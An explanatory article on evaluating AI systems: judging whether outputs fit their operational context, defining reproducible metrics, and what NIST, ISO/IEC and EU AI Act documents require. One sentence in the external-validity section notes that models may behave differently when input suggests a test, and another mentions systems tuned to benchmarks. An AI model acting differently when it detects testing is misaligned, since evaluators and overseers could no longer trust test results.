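# Judging whether AI outputs fit their operational context, and defining precise, reproducible performance metrics

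## What it means for an output to fit its setting and for a metric to be reproducible

Evaluating an AI system means judging its outputs against stated requirements and summarising those judgements, usually as a number. Companies use these numbers to choose between products and to decide when to release one. An evaluator has to decide what makes an output acceptable where people will use it, and define the measurement exactly enough that other evaluators can repeat it and get the same result. Ergonomics, quality management and metrology (the science of measurement) had a vocabulary for both tasks well before language models existed, but agreed practice for AI is much newer. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in its announcement *Towards Best Practices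 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### One answer, two readers

Someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot recommends eating a little less, weighing in once or twice a week, measuring the waist every two weeks and cutting portions slightly if nothing has changed after two or three weeks. This is sound advice for most adults. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) paired the answer with the profile of an invented 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. For her, weighing, measuring and restricting food are relapse triggers. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only in its last lines.

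The case comes from a larger comparison, in which researchers collected answers from three leading models of 2025 to questions about health and money. Another AI model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). With the profiles of highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while for users with few vulnerabilities the scores rose a little. Including up to five facts about the user in the question did not fully close the gap.

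The measured size of the drop may be inaccurate, because the scoring instructions allowed the grading model to deduct a point for highly vulnerable users, and the researchers did not formally check its scores against human experts. Still, a one-point deduction does not account for the whole drop of about two points, and the anorexia case is plausible without a scoring model.

An output is correct if it agrees with the facts or an answer key, and appropriate if it meets the requirements of its intended use in a stated setting. The weight-loss answer was correct for both readers but appropriate for only one. A cautious output can also be inappropriate. If a pharmacist asks for the maximum dose of a drug, a reply that only advises seeing a doctor is harmless but does not help. Under NIST's (2025) rules for ARIA, a pilot programme for testing AI applications, an application violates a guardrail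 if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content.

### Model and system

It also matters whether an evaluation judges the model or the whole system. In an invented example, a retailer's refund assistant grants, refuses or escalates refund requests and flags suspected fraud. It runs on a general-purpose language model rented from a vendor. The system is that model together with the retailer's instructions, the link to the order records, the chat window and the safeguards, as people use them. If the instructions contain an outdated returns policy, even an excellent model will apply it, and customers will get wrong decisions. Kempermann and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations test the model on isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or the patterns of real use. The results therefore describe only one component of the system that the retailer has to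 accept or reject.

### Operational context and validation

The ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) provides the usual way to describe a setting. It defines the context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment", where the environment can be technical, physical, social, cultural or organizational. NIST adopted this definition for ARIA. Operational context is the context of use of an AI system.

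The refund assistant's users are the customers and the employees who handle escalated cases, since ISO counts people who operate or support a system among its users. A customer's goal is to get their money back. The task is what the customer does to reach that goal, such as finding an order number and describing a fault. The order records are a resource, and the surroundings include consumer law and the weeks after Christmas, when many returns arrive at once.

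"Operational context" also has a narrower use that can mislead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the background conditions of the test itself: how the evaluator accesses the system, and with which settings, tools and computing budget. An evaluator has to record these conditions because they affect the result, but they don't describe the setting where the output will be used.

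ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of a product. Appropriateness is similar. Evaluators can establish that a model's outputs are appropriate for certain people doing certain things, but not that they are appropriate in general.

In quality management, establishing that an output fits its setting is called validation. The ISO 9000 wording that NIST quotes defines it as confirmation by objective evidence that something fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". A retailer that has validated its assistant for shoe returns has therefore not validated it for flight-delay compensation, even if the same model could handle both. NIST quotes the 2015 edition, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced in May 2026. The new edition modified some definitions, so a test plan that relies on the term should name the edition it follows.

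### From construct to benchmark

Between a requirement and a number stand several steps, and each has its own term.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property that an evaluation is meant to measure | "Handles refund requests correctly" |
| Criterion | A statement about an output that a grader can mark as met or not met | "The decision agrees with the returns policy" |
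| Grader | The person, program or AI model that decides whether an output meets a criterion | A customer service supervisor with the policy at hand |
| Metric | A fully specified rule that turns graded outputs into a number | The share of test requests for which the output meets every criterion |
| Pass mark | The value of a metric that a system must reach before its owner accepts it for a use | The lowest share at which the retailer lets the assistant decide without review |
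| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method | A stored set of refund requests with the right decision for each |
| Protocol | The full written procedure of a test, from item selection to scoring | Everything another team would need in order to run the same test |

A mistake at one step carries through to the later ones. The intended use determines what the construct means. For example, a retailer that wants to keep its customers means something different by "correctly" than one that is losing money to fraud. The criteria make sense only as signs of the construct, and they determine what the metric counts. A benchmark includes all of these choices, so a team that adopts a public benchmark also adopts its builders' construct, even if the team needs a different one.

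*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining the construct precisely before the test, stating what it leaves out and measuring its components separately. The refund assistant's construct covers at least the decision, the explanation and the fraud flag. If these were blended into a single score, an assistant that decides well but often flags honest customers as fraudsters could look passable.

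People often confuse metrics with criteria. CHAI's *Definitions*, a glossary from a coalition for AI in health care, describes a metric as a "criterion or standard". Carro and colleagues explain that once a team confuses a metric with the criterion behind it, the team can no longer ask whether the metric is suitable. For example, if the retailer defines good service as an average reply time under one minute, an employee can't object that fast but wrong replies are bad service, because they meet the definition.

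The meanings of "benchmark" and "evaluation" also vary. The network's guidance calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" only for the whole activity.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) begin validation one step earlier, with the claim someone wants to make. The evaluator decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, then states it explicitly. The graded outputs are almost enough on their own to establish that "the assistant's decisions matched the policy on these test requests." The broader claim that "the assistant handles refund requests correctly" also requires an argument that the requests and the criteria represent the work.

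### Precision, repeatability and reproducibility

"Precise" has an everyday sense and a technical one, and AI evaluation needs both. In the everyday sense, a precisely defined metric leaves no choices open, so two people who apply it to the same graded outputs get the same number. In metrology, precision is a property of results. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between values from repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Metrologists usually report it as a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation.

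How much results vary depends on what stays the same between measurements. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* keeps the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place the same, with only a short time between measurements. Repeatability is the closeness of agreement between results under those conditions. For reproducibility, JCGM varies the place, operators and measuring system, and asks that the specification state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

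These ideas apply to AI with little change. The operators are the evaluation team, and the measuring system is the test items, code and graders. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats the same test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when a different team runs it with its own setup. However, the object being measured is less stable than a block of metal. A vendor can change how it serves a model without changing the model's name, so a second team may measure a different object without knowing it.

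In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that AI research has an advantage over most sciences because anyone can copy code, data and models. Reproducibility has still proved fragile, since different implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently. Nguyen separates results reproducibility, where a new implementation gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where varied setups lead to similar conclusions. A retailer may care more about the conclusion, because two teams can get similar values that fall on either side of the pass mark and lead to opposite decisions.

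### Why a reproducible number can be wrong

A person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times and gets readings of 72.0, 71.9 and 72.1 kg. The standard deviation is 0.1 kg, so the scale is quite precise, but it is wrong. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* gives the metrologists' definition of measurement error as the difference between the measured value and a reference value, which here averages 72 − 70 = 2 kg. JCGM's entry on precision notes that people sometimes mistakenly use the word to mean accuracy, which this scale lacks.

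Now suppose a clinic in another town owns a scale of the same make, which the manufacturer adjusted with the same faulty test weight. Different staff weigh the same person and also read 72. The result is reproducible, but the error is still 2 kg. A scale from another manufacturer would probably have exposed it. Agreement between two teams is evidence only against errors they do not share. If two teams test the refund assistant with the same answer key, based on last year's returns policy, they will agree and both be wrong.

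A badly calibrated scale still measures weight, but a doctor can't learn from any scale how fit a patient is. Similarly, a count of polite replies can be exact and repeatable without measuring whether the assistant handles refund requests correctly. This fault is harder to catch than bad calibration because there is no reference value to compare the result with. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines a construct as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. Evaluators have to argue that their number reflects the concept, by giving reasons for their choice of tasks and metrics and by comparing the results with those of other tests of the same concept.

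A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test conditions. A test can have either without the other. A set of refund requests might represent the construct well by covering every clause of the policy, but consist entirely of tidy English paragraphs, when real customers send fragments and photographs of torn boxes. Another test might use real customer messages but score only speed. External validity is harder to establish for models because their behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test.

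The safety scores in *Safe for Whom?* show that a metric can be precise without being valid for a particular setting. GPT-5's answers to the questions about money averaged 5.04, with a standard error of 0.03, when scored without user profiles. The same answers averaged 3.22 when scored with the profiles of highly vulnerable users. The small standard error suggests that a similar batch of questions, scored in the same way, would again average close to 5, but it doesn't show that the advice would be that safe for the single parent with credit card debt and no savings described in one of the profiles.

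An evaluator who attaches a number to a system therefore has to establish what counts as acceptable in that setting, whether another team would get the same number, and whether the number holds in use. For the refund assistant, the retailer has to decide what is acceptable before testing begins, and it cannot work this out from data afterwards. A second team can check whether it gets the same number without involving customers. Whether the number holds in use depends on what happens when real customers ask for refunds.

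## What published standards require and what they leave to the evaluator

A retailer that wants to test its refund assistant can draw on documents about AI quality from standards bodies, governments and regulators. An evaluator can check whether each one specifies the metric, the test procedure or the pass mark, but most specify much less than their titles suggest.

These documents also differ in whether they are binding. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Some of these are Technical Specifications (TS), a form that ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development. A voluntary standard can still bind a supplier if a customer writes it into the contract. Laws and government rules bind the organisations they name, regardless of any contract.

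### Fit to the setting

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. One of the framework's four functions, Measure, covers tests and metrics. In *Measure*, the section of its online playbook on this function, NIST suggests choosing tests that show whether a system is "fit for purpose and functioning as claimed". NIST argues that AI systems depend on the context in which developers built them and transfer poorly to other contexts, so organisations will need local evaluations.

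To account for the setting, the playbook suggests that organisations assess the external validity of all their measurements and compare the people they expected to use the system with those who actually use it. If the retailer tested its assistant on messages from online shoppers and then opened it to in-store shoppers, it would have to check whether the old results still applied. NIST also recommends looking for clusters of serious failures that an average could hide. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

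ISO and IEC approach fit through a quality model, a structured list of the properties a good system has. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, adapts their list for ordinary software to AI. The model provides consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality, according to the scope statement in *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev*, a CEN/CENELEC project to adopt the standard in Europe. An organisation can also check its own requirements against the list for omissions.

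The list includes "context coverage", the extent to which a system works in the operational contexts that its owner requires. TS 25058, the guidance that accompanies the model, divides this property into context completeness and flexibility (ISO/IEC, 2024). Context completeness, as the older software standards use the term, concerns the contexts named in the requirements, while flexibility concerns contexts beyond them. For the refund assistant, completeness might cover returns by post and returns in the weeks after Christmas, while flexibility would matter when customers began writing in a language nobody had planned for. The owner writes the list of contexts, which is a weakness because a retailer that names only easy ones can report complete coverage.

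The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a different emphasis because it deals with the most serious risks from very capable models. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound within the test itself, for example because no fault in the test software produced it. These requirements apply to the evaluation, not the model's score, so a model can do badly in an evaluation that meets all three.

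### Metrics and test procedures

TS 25058 leaves the choice of metric to the evaluator, who should base it on the type of problem and the stakeholders' objectives. According to its introduction, it does not state "exact measurements and thresholds" because these vary with the nature of each system. It lists test methods and when each is suitable. A panel of experts can review the results if the system replaces expert judgement. Field trials are suitable when conditions in use may differ from those in the test. In metamorphic testing, the evaluator checks whether a known relationship between inputs and outputs holds. For example, changing the customer's name in a refund request should not change the decision.

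The guidance is firmer about data. Developers should train and test on different data, and the test data should represent actual operating conditions. They should also agree on the final settings with the business users. For the retailer, one such setting is how suspicious a request must look before the assistant flags it as possible fraud. ISO/IEC published TS 25058 in January 2024 and have since marked it for revision.

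TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) gives a more exact method for measuring the performance of systems that sort things into classes. The refund assistant does this when it grants, refuses or escalates a request and when it flags fraud, but not when it writes an explanation to the customer. The draft that ISO/IEC (2026) issued in July to replace TS 4213 adds regression (predicting a quantity), clustering (finding groups) and recommendation, but its title does not mention generated text. The retailer could therefore use the standard to help measure the decision and the fraud flag, but would need another source for measuring the explanation.

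TS 25058 refers readers to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series on software testing in general, for the details of testing. ISO/IEC 42119 is a newer series on testing AI. Both cover how to plan and carry out tests, so they can help the retailer organise its work but not decide what score the assistant needs.

The Australian government also sets rules for its own use of AI. Under *Statement 12*, agencies "must" identify, assess and select metrics appropriate to the AI system. They should combine several metrics because a single one can give false confidence, though irrelevant ones can raise false alarms. The rule suggests eleven kinds of metric, from error rates to the number of times a person has to intervene. Agencies then have to compare the harm from different mistakes, such as missing a cyberattack and treating a legitimate user as a threat. They "should" also verify that the metrics correctly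 reflect failures and successes.

That last check is necessary even for metrics the rule suggests. One of its examples for generated text is BLEU, which scores an output by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text. "You are eligible for a refund" and "You are not eligible for a refund" share nearly all their words, so a high BLEU score would be poor evidence that the assistant had told a customer the right thing.

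### The European rule on accuracy

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main binding law here, although its accuracy rule covers only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. The refund assistant would probably fall outside both groups, but similar software that decided who receives public benefits would be high-risk.

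*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods with metrology bodies and others, so the legislators knew that existing methods were incomplete.

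Two other parts of the law narrow the provider's choice. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, from the law's preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is acceptable today could become too low as better systems appear. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A probabilistic threshold could be a limit on how often the system makes a certain error. Setting the threshold before the test is important because a provider that set it afterwards could always choose one that the system had passed.

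No provider has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were not ready on time. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

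### Standards still in preparation

The late standards are voluntary "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to give the law technical content. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, and the EU's Official Journal lists it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

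The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delays in developing the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. A year later they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, and were still developing the rest. According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the responsible committee is developing 35 standards.

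The standard that matters most for Article 15 is at an early stage. It is part 4 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which will contain terms, requirements and guidance on accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry in the German standards institute's project list, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on part 4, sixteen months before the first accuracy obligations apply. The committee appears to have split accuracy off from part 2, since DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still titles that part "Accuracy and robustness" although the summary below is about transparency. Part 4 will apply across sectors, including to hospitals, employers and banks, so it is unlikely to set a single pass mark.

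The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points companies to the code of practice instead. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards can give a company a presumption of compliance.

In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up the development of standards by writing "zero drafts", thorough proposals based on public comments that it hands over to standards bodies. NIST's *Outline* (2025) sets out the plan for one on testing and evaluating AI. NIST will submit the draft to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members will decide what the standard contains, and NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. As of NIST's update on 30 July 2026, the testing draft was still an outline, while a companion draft on documentation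 had reached public comment.

The outline will lead to a general framework rather than detailed rules for tests, because NIST considers that the field is developing too rapidly for such rules. The most useful part for a buyer is the distinction between validation and verification. Verification establishes only whether a system meets its specification. The vendor of the refund assistant's language model knows how it built the model but probably not how each customer will use it. The retailer knows its customers and its returns policy but lacks the vendor's technical knowledge. The retailer would therefore still need to do its own validation even if the vendor supplied a certificate of verification.

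NIST gives its more specific advice in separate documents. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests, and AI 800-3 covers statistics. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, is meant for many applications.

### Metric, procedure or pass mark

| Document | Who has to follow it | Metric | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure function | Nobody (voluntary) | The organisation chooses it and records why | Suggested actions | The organisation defines "acceptable limits" |
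| ISO/IEC 25059 | Nobody (voluntary) | Names qualities to measure | None | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Nobody (voluntary) | The evaluator chooses it to suit the problem | A choice of methods | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Nobody (voluntary) | Measures of classification performance | Specified for classification | None |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The provider chooses and declares it | Testing before release, method open | The provider sets it before the test |
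| EU code, Appendix 3 | Companies that sign the code | Open | Must be valid and reproducible | None |
| *Statement 12* | Australian government agencies | The agency selects several | Comparison of trade-offs | None |
| NIST, testing outline | Nobody (proposal) | Open | General framework | None |

None of the documents in the table sets a score that a system must reach. Only TS 4213 specifies how to measure performance, and it applies to one kind of task. ISO/IEC 25059 supplies a vocabulary, and the EU code covers how well the evaluation is done.

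Published standards that leave the value of a pass mark open differ in whether they require one at all. Under the AI Act, a provider must have a threshold before it tests. NIST recommends that organisations define limits, but following this recommendation is voluntary. An Australian agency could satisfy the wording of *Statement 12* by choosing a good set of metrics without deciding what result would be good enough.

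### Should a standard fix the pass mark?

It makes sense to leave the pass mark to the evaluator because the right level depends on what each mistake costs. A shop that sells phones loses more from a fraudulent refund than one that sells socks, and may accept more false alarms to prevent it. A pass mark also means little unless the test is specified. If a standard required 95% correct decisions but let suppliers choose the test requests, they could pass by choosing easy ones. The standard would have to specify the requests too, and a set written for every retailer would not match any one retailer's returns policy.

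The slow pace of standard-setting is another reason. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and the first harmonised standard. A pass mark set at the start of such a period could be too low by the end because the systems would have improved.

But flexibility also lets the company with the most to gain from a pass choose the metric, the threshold and the test items, which makes the rule hard to enforce. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats whether a provider has documented the system's accuracy as a yes-or-no question. Deciding whether the thresholds suit the intended use requires "a contextual assessment". An inspector can confirm the documentation by looking at a file, but has to argue with the provider about whether the thresholds are suitable.

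Buyers have a similar problem when they compare products. Two suppliers could each declare an accuracy level for their refund software, one measured on simple returns and the other on disputed ones. Even if both figures were honest, a retailer could not tell from them which product was better.

Vague requirements also burden companies that want to comply. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the AI Act does not clearly define these three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a gap between the law's terminology and research on machine learning. The European Union acknowledged that the missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and warned that companies and countries could interpret the rules differently. Its decision to postpone the rules suggests that the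 word "appropriate" gave companies too little guidance.

These objections give a stronger reason to standardise the procedure than to standardise the pass mark. If suppliers had to use the same measurement method, describe their test items and publish the reasons for their threshold, buyers could compare products and inspectors would have something definite to check. The threshold could still vary with the use. NIST already suggests part of this by advising organisations to record their criteria for selecting metrics, including the metrics they considered but did not use. A fixed minimum makes more sense for a product like a smoke alarm, which does the same job in every building.

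Stricter standards would also give more power to the people who write them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November 2026 that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent. If a committee set an acceptable number of wrong refusals of a public benefit, the people who might be refused would have good reason to want to know how it chose that number.

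Evidence about which kind of standard works better is lacking. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report NIST commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. Lane proposes starting with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how the work put into a standard should lead to the desired result. Evaluators would take measurements before and after the standard appeared and compare organisations it affected with similar ones it did not.

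For a standard on refund software, the chain might run from publication to adoption to better tests to fewer wrong decisions. Researchers could compare complaints at retailers that adopted the standard with complaints at those that did not. This would be difficult because careful retailers might be more likely to adopt a standard and already less likely to make mistakes. The models would also improve during the study, with or without a standard. If few retailers adopted it, the researchers would need to find out why. Lane points out that low adoption can mean companies have not heard of a standard, which publicity can correct. It can also mean the standard does not suit its purpose, which its developers should have dealt with when they set its goals.

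## Describing the setting before testing

Published standards don't specify the metric or the pass mark, so the retailer has to work them out from its own setting. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), many organisations have policies that require testing and validation, but few can produce evidence of how a system performs where people use it. They may have abstract model scores and know their own work in detail, but they usually lack a structured way to turn the two into evidence. A written description of the operational context is a start, and the evaluator needs it before choosing test items.

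### What to write down

The description begins with the people who use the system or are affected by it. Some of the refund assistant's customers are returning something for the first time, and others know the returns policy well enough to exploit it. With other systems, the people most affected may never use the system. A job applicant, for example, doesn't see the software that ranks applications.

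The evaluator should next name the decision narrowly. "Customer service" is too broad to test, while "grant, refuse or escalate this refund request" is about right. It also matters whether the system decides or only advises. If it drafts decisions for an employee to approve, the evaluator has to test the system and the employee together, since the employee may correct some errors and miss others.

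The description should present inputs as they arrive in practice. Customers send fragments typed on a phone, and the order records may be a day behind. The evaluator should also note what information the system never receives. The assistant can't phone the courier about a lost parcel, as an experienced employee could. Testing the assistant with complete, up-to-date records would make its job easier than it really is.

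Time pressure limits human review, because reviewers can catch errors only if they have enough time and information to disagree with the system. "A human reviews the output" is therefore incomplete. The evaluator also needs to know how long the reviewer has for each case, what the reviewer sees on screen and whether the reviewer may overrule the system.

How much harm an error does depends on what happens to the output. The shop can't easily recover a refund once it has paid, but it can reverse a refusal if the customer objects. A fraud flag may stay on the customer's account and affect later requests, and the customer can't object to it because they never see it.

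Finally, the description lists the uses that the retailer excludes and what should happen when one comes up anyway. For example, the retailer may decide that the assistant shouldn't handle injury claims, but customers will still write to it about injuries such as a burn from a faulty kettle. If the description specifies that the assistant must pass such messages to an employee, the evaluator can test whether it does.

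Someone who does the work should then compare the draft with a few recent cases, including some that went wrong. If a real request doesn't fit the description, either the description is incomplete or the retailer has found another use to exclude.

### Context specification

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) set out a fuller method, context specification, which turns people's vague concerns about a system into named constructs before anyone chooses a metric. Without it, they argue, organisations base decisions on convenient measures that gradually stop reflecting what matters, and blame or credit the model for effects that have other causes. If refunds rose in the assistant's first month, for example, a manager might blame the assistant when the cause was a more generous returns policy.

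The team first collects information about the setting. This includes a list of the people involved and their roles, the system's purpose and foreseeable variations in its use, the workplace's constraints and habits, existing documents and logs, and any rules that apply.

The next step is elicitation, which means using interviews, workshops, surveys and reading to draw out what people know. Some of this knowledge is explicit, like the written returns policy, but much of the rest is tacit. For instance, experienced employees may refund cheap items without asking for them back because the postage would cost more than the item. A language model can summarise policies and logs and suggest topics for discussion, but informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure usually come out only in conversation. Holmes and colleagues therefore use automated extraction to supplement interviews.

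In systematization, the team groups and filters the concerns, then defines them as constructs. One employee at the retailer might complain that the assistant is curt, another that customers phone to ask what its answer meant, and a third that people don't believe its refusals. All three complaints may point to one construct, such as "the explanation lets the customer understand the decision".

The team also looks for linking mechanisms, which are plausible paths from the system's behaviour, through what people do with it, to an outcome. For example, a customer whose request is wrongly refused might assume that the decision is final and give up without complaining. If this happens often, the retailer would see few complaints and conclude that wrong refusals are rare, even though the number of complaints is a poor indicator of them.

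A mechanism like this is a hypothesis until someone checks it. The assistant's outputs aren't enough to check it, so the evaluator would have to contact customers whose requests the assistant refused. Holmes and colleagues distinguish questions that evaluators can answer "in silico", using tests run entirely on a computer, from questions that require observation "in situ", where people use the system. Controlled tests are easier to reproduce, while observation captures more of the setting but introduces more variation. By sorting the questions early, the retailer can see which ones a benchmark can't answer.

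The resulting context brief records the people involved, the intended and likely uses, the constraints, the decision points, the suspected mechanisms and the open questions. It links each concern to a construct and each construct to possible indicators. It contains no final metrics, so the team still has to turn the constructs into criteria that a grader can apply.

### The rail operator's hiring tool

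Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical rail operator that has 1,000 employees. The operator wants to use a supplier's AI system to help recruit Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. The system ranks applicants and predicts how well each would do in the job. Human resources (HR) staff can also ask a chatbot about the candidates. The supplier promises faster and more consistent shortlists.

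The team maps the existing hiring process, searches policies with the help of a language model, and interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Some HR staff also try a mock-up under realistic conditions. The team then matches each concern with a construct.

| Concern | Construct |
|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity |
| Do employees rely on it too much and lose important skills? | Over-reliance |
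| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability |
| Who consistently benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

The sample brief describes HR screeners who have many applications, little time and little insight into how the system ranks people. They may accept a ranking, override it or escalate it, but they are getting used to trusting the system's top choices. Under time pressure, a ranking meant as advice could in effect become the decision. The chatbot's summary could also settle a screener's opinion of a candidate before the screener reads the application. The system may also select for the wrong skills, since controllers have to manage disruptions.

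These suspicions raise questions the operator can investigate. How often do screeners override the ranking, and in which direction? Do they read the summary or the application first? Does anyone record the overrides? Benchmarking the system's ranking accuracy would not answer these questions, because they are about what the screeners do.

The constructs need clearer definitions. Holmes and colleagues criticise evaluations that treat labels like "helpfulness" as self-evident, but "over-reliance" also needs a definition. It could mean that a screener accepts a ranking they would have rejected after reading the full application. Another team could test for that by giving screeners some applications with the ranking and others without it.

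The case is invented, so it can't show that operators with a context brief make better decisions than those without one. Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real organisations, with real limits on time, staff and money.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST's draft AI 200-2 covers the whole evaluation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A TEVV-Athlon is an assessment that an organisation assembles from several parts to suit its objectives, much as a decathlon combines ten events.

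*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first states what it wants to find out and organises the evaluation around that. It then decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and interprets them for the people who have to make a decision. A context brief would supply much of what the first stage needs.

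In the assessment, Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the refund assistant, one Block might be the correctness of the decision and another the customer's understanding of the explanation. An Event might be a session in which employees play customers with prepared stories. A Tool might be a program that compares each decision with the returns policy. The session could produce data on both Blocks, but the program could produce data only on the decision. If the retailer ran only the program, it would have no data on whether customers understood the explanations. A grid of Blocks against Events and Tools would show this gap.

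These terms may still change. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026 and asked specifically about its definitions.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer can tune a system for a benchmark without improving it in use, so the draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests. Marks adds, from experience with security assessments, that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without assessing the right risk. The same could happen to context briefs if teams copied them from one project to the next. Marks suggests that managers ask what the evaluators did not test, and whether a vendor's benchmark results are evidence about the buyer's use.

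### Operational design domains and intended-use statements

Other fields had to limit where systems may operate long before chatbots existed. In automated driving, SAE International's standard J3016 defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include road type, area, weather and time of day. A motorway driving system, for example, might work only on divided roads, in daylight and below a certain speed. The car can detect most of these conditions with its sensors and maps. When it is about to leave the domain, it can alert the driver to take over or, if designed to, stop safely. Testers can vary one condition at a time and concentrate on the edges of the domain, such as dusk or light snow.

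Makers of medical devices write an intended-use statement, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who should use it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The statement limited it to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and named the camera that clinics had to use. The instructions also ruled out some patients, including pregnant women. Limits this narrow let a manufacturer recruit matching patients and measure how often the device is right. But the limits are in the paperwork, so they hold only if clinics follow them.

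An operational design domain omits passengers' reasons for travelling because they don't affect the driving, whereas an intended-use statement mostly covers purpose and people. The refund assistant needs both kinds of limit because its retailer cares about the condition of the order records as well as who is asking for what.

A general-purpose assistant lacks the single purpose that an intended-use statement requires. The same person may ask it for a poem and then for the dose of a medicine, so the user sets the purpose with each message. Without a defined set of cases, an evaluator can't draw a representative sample.

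An assistant also has no equivalent of the car's sensors. A car can measure its speed, but whether a message falls outside an assistant's limits depends on what the message means and sometimes on facts it doesn't contain. For example, the 17-year-old who asked about losing weight didn't mention anorexia. A developer can add a second model to screen messages, but that model will make mistakes too, most likely on the unclear messages where the limit matters most.

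The Frontier Model Forum also asks for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI because of its "unique challenges", in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). The forum is supported by industry, and its member firms, which develop these systems, have an interest in the guidance because they would have to work with it.

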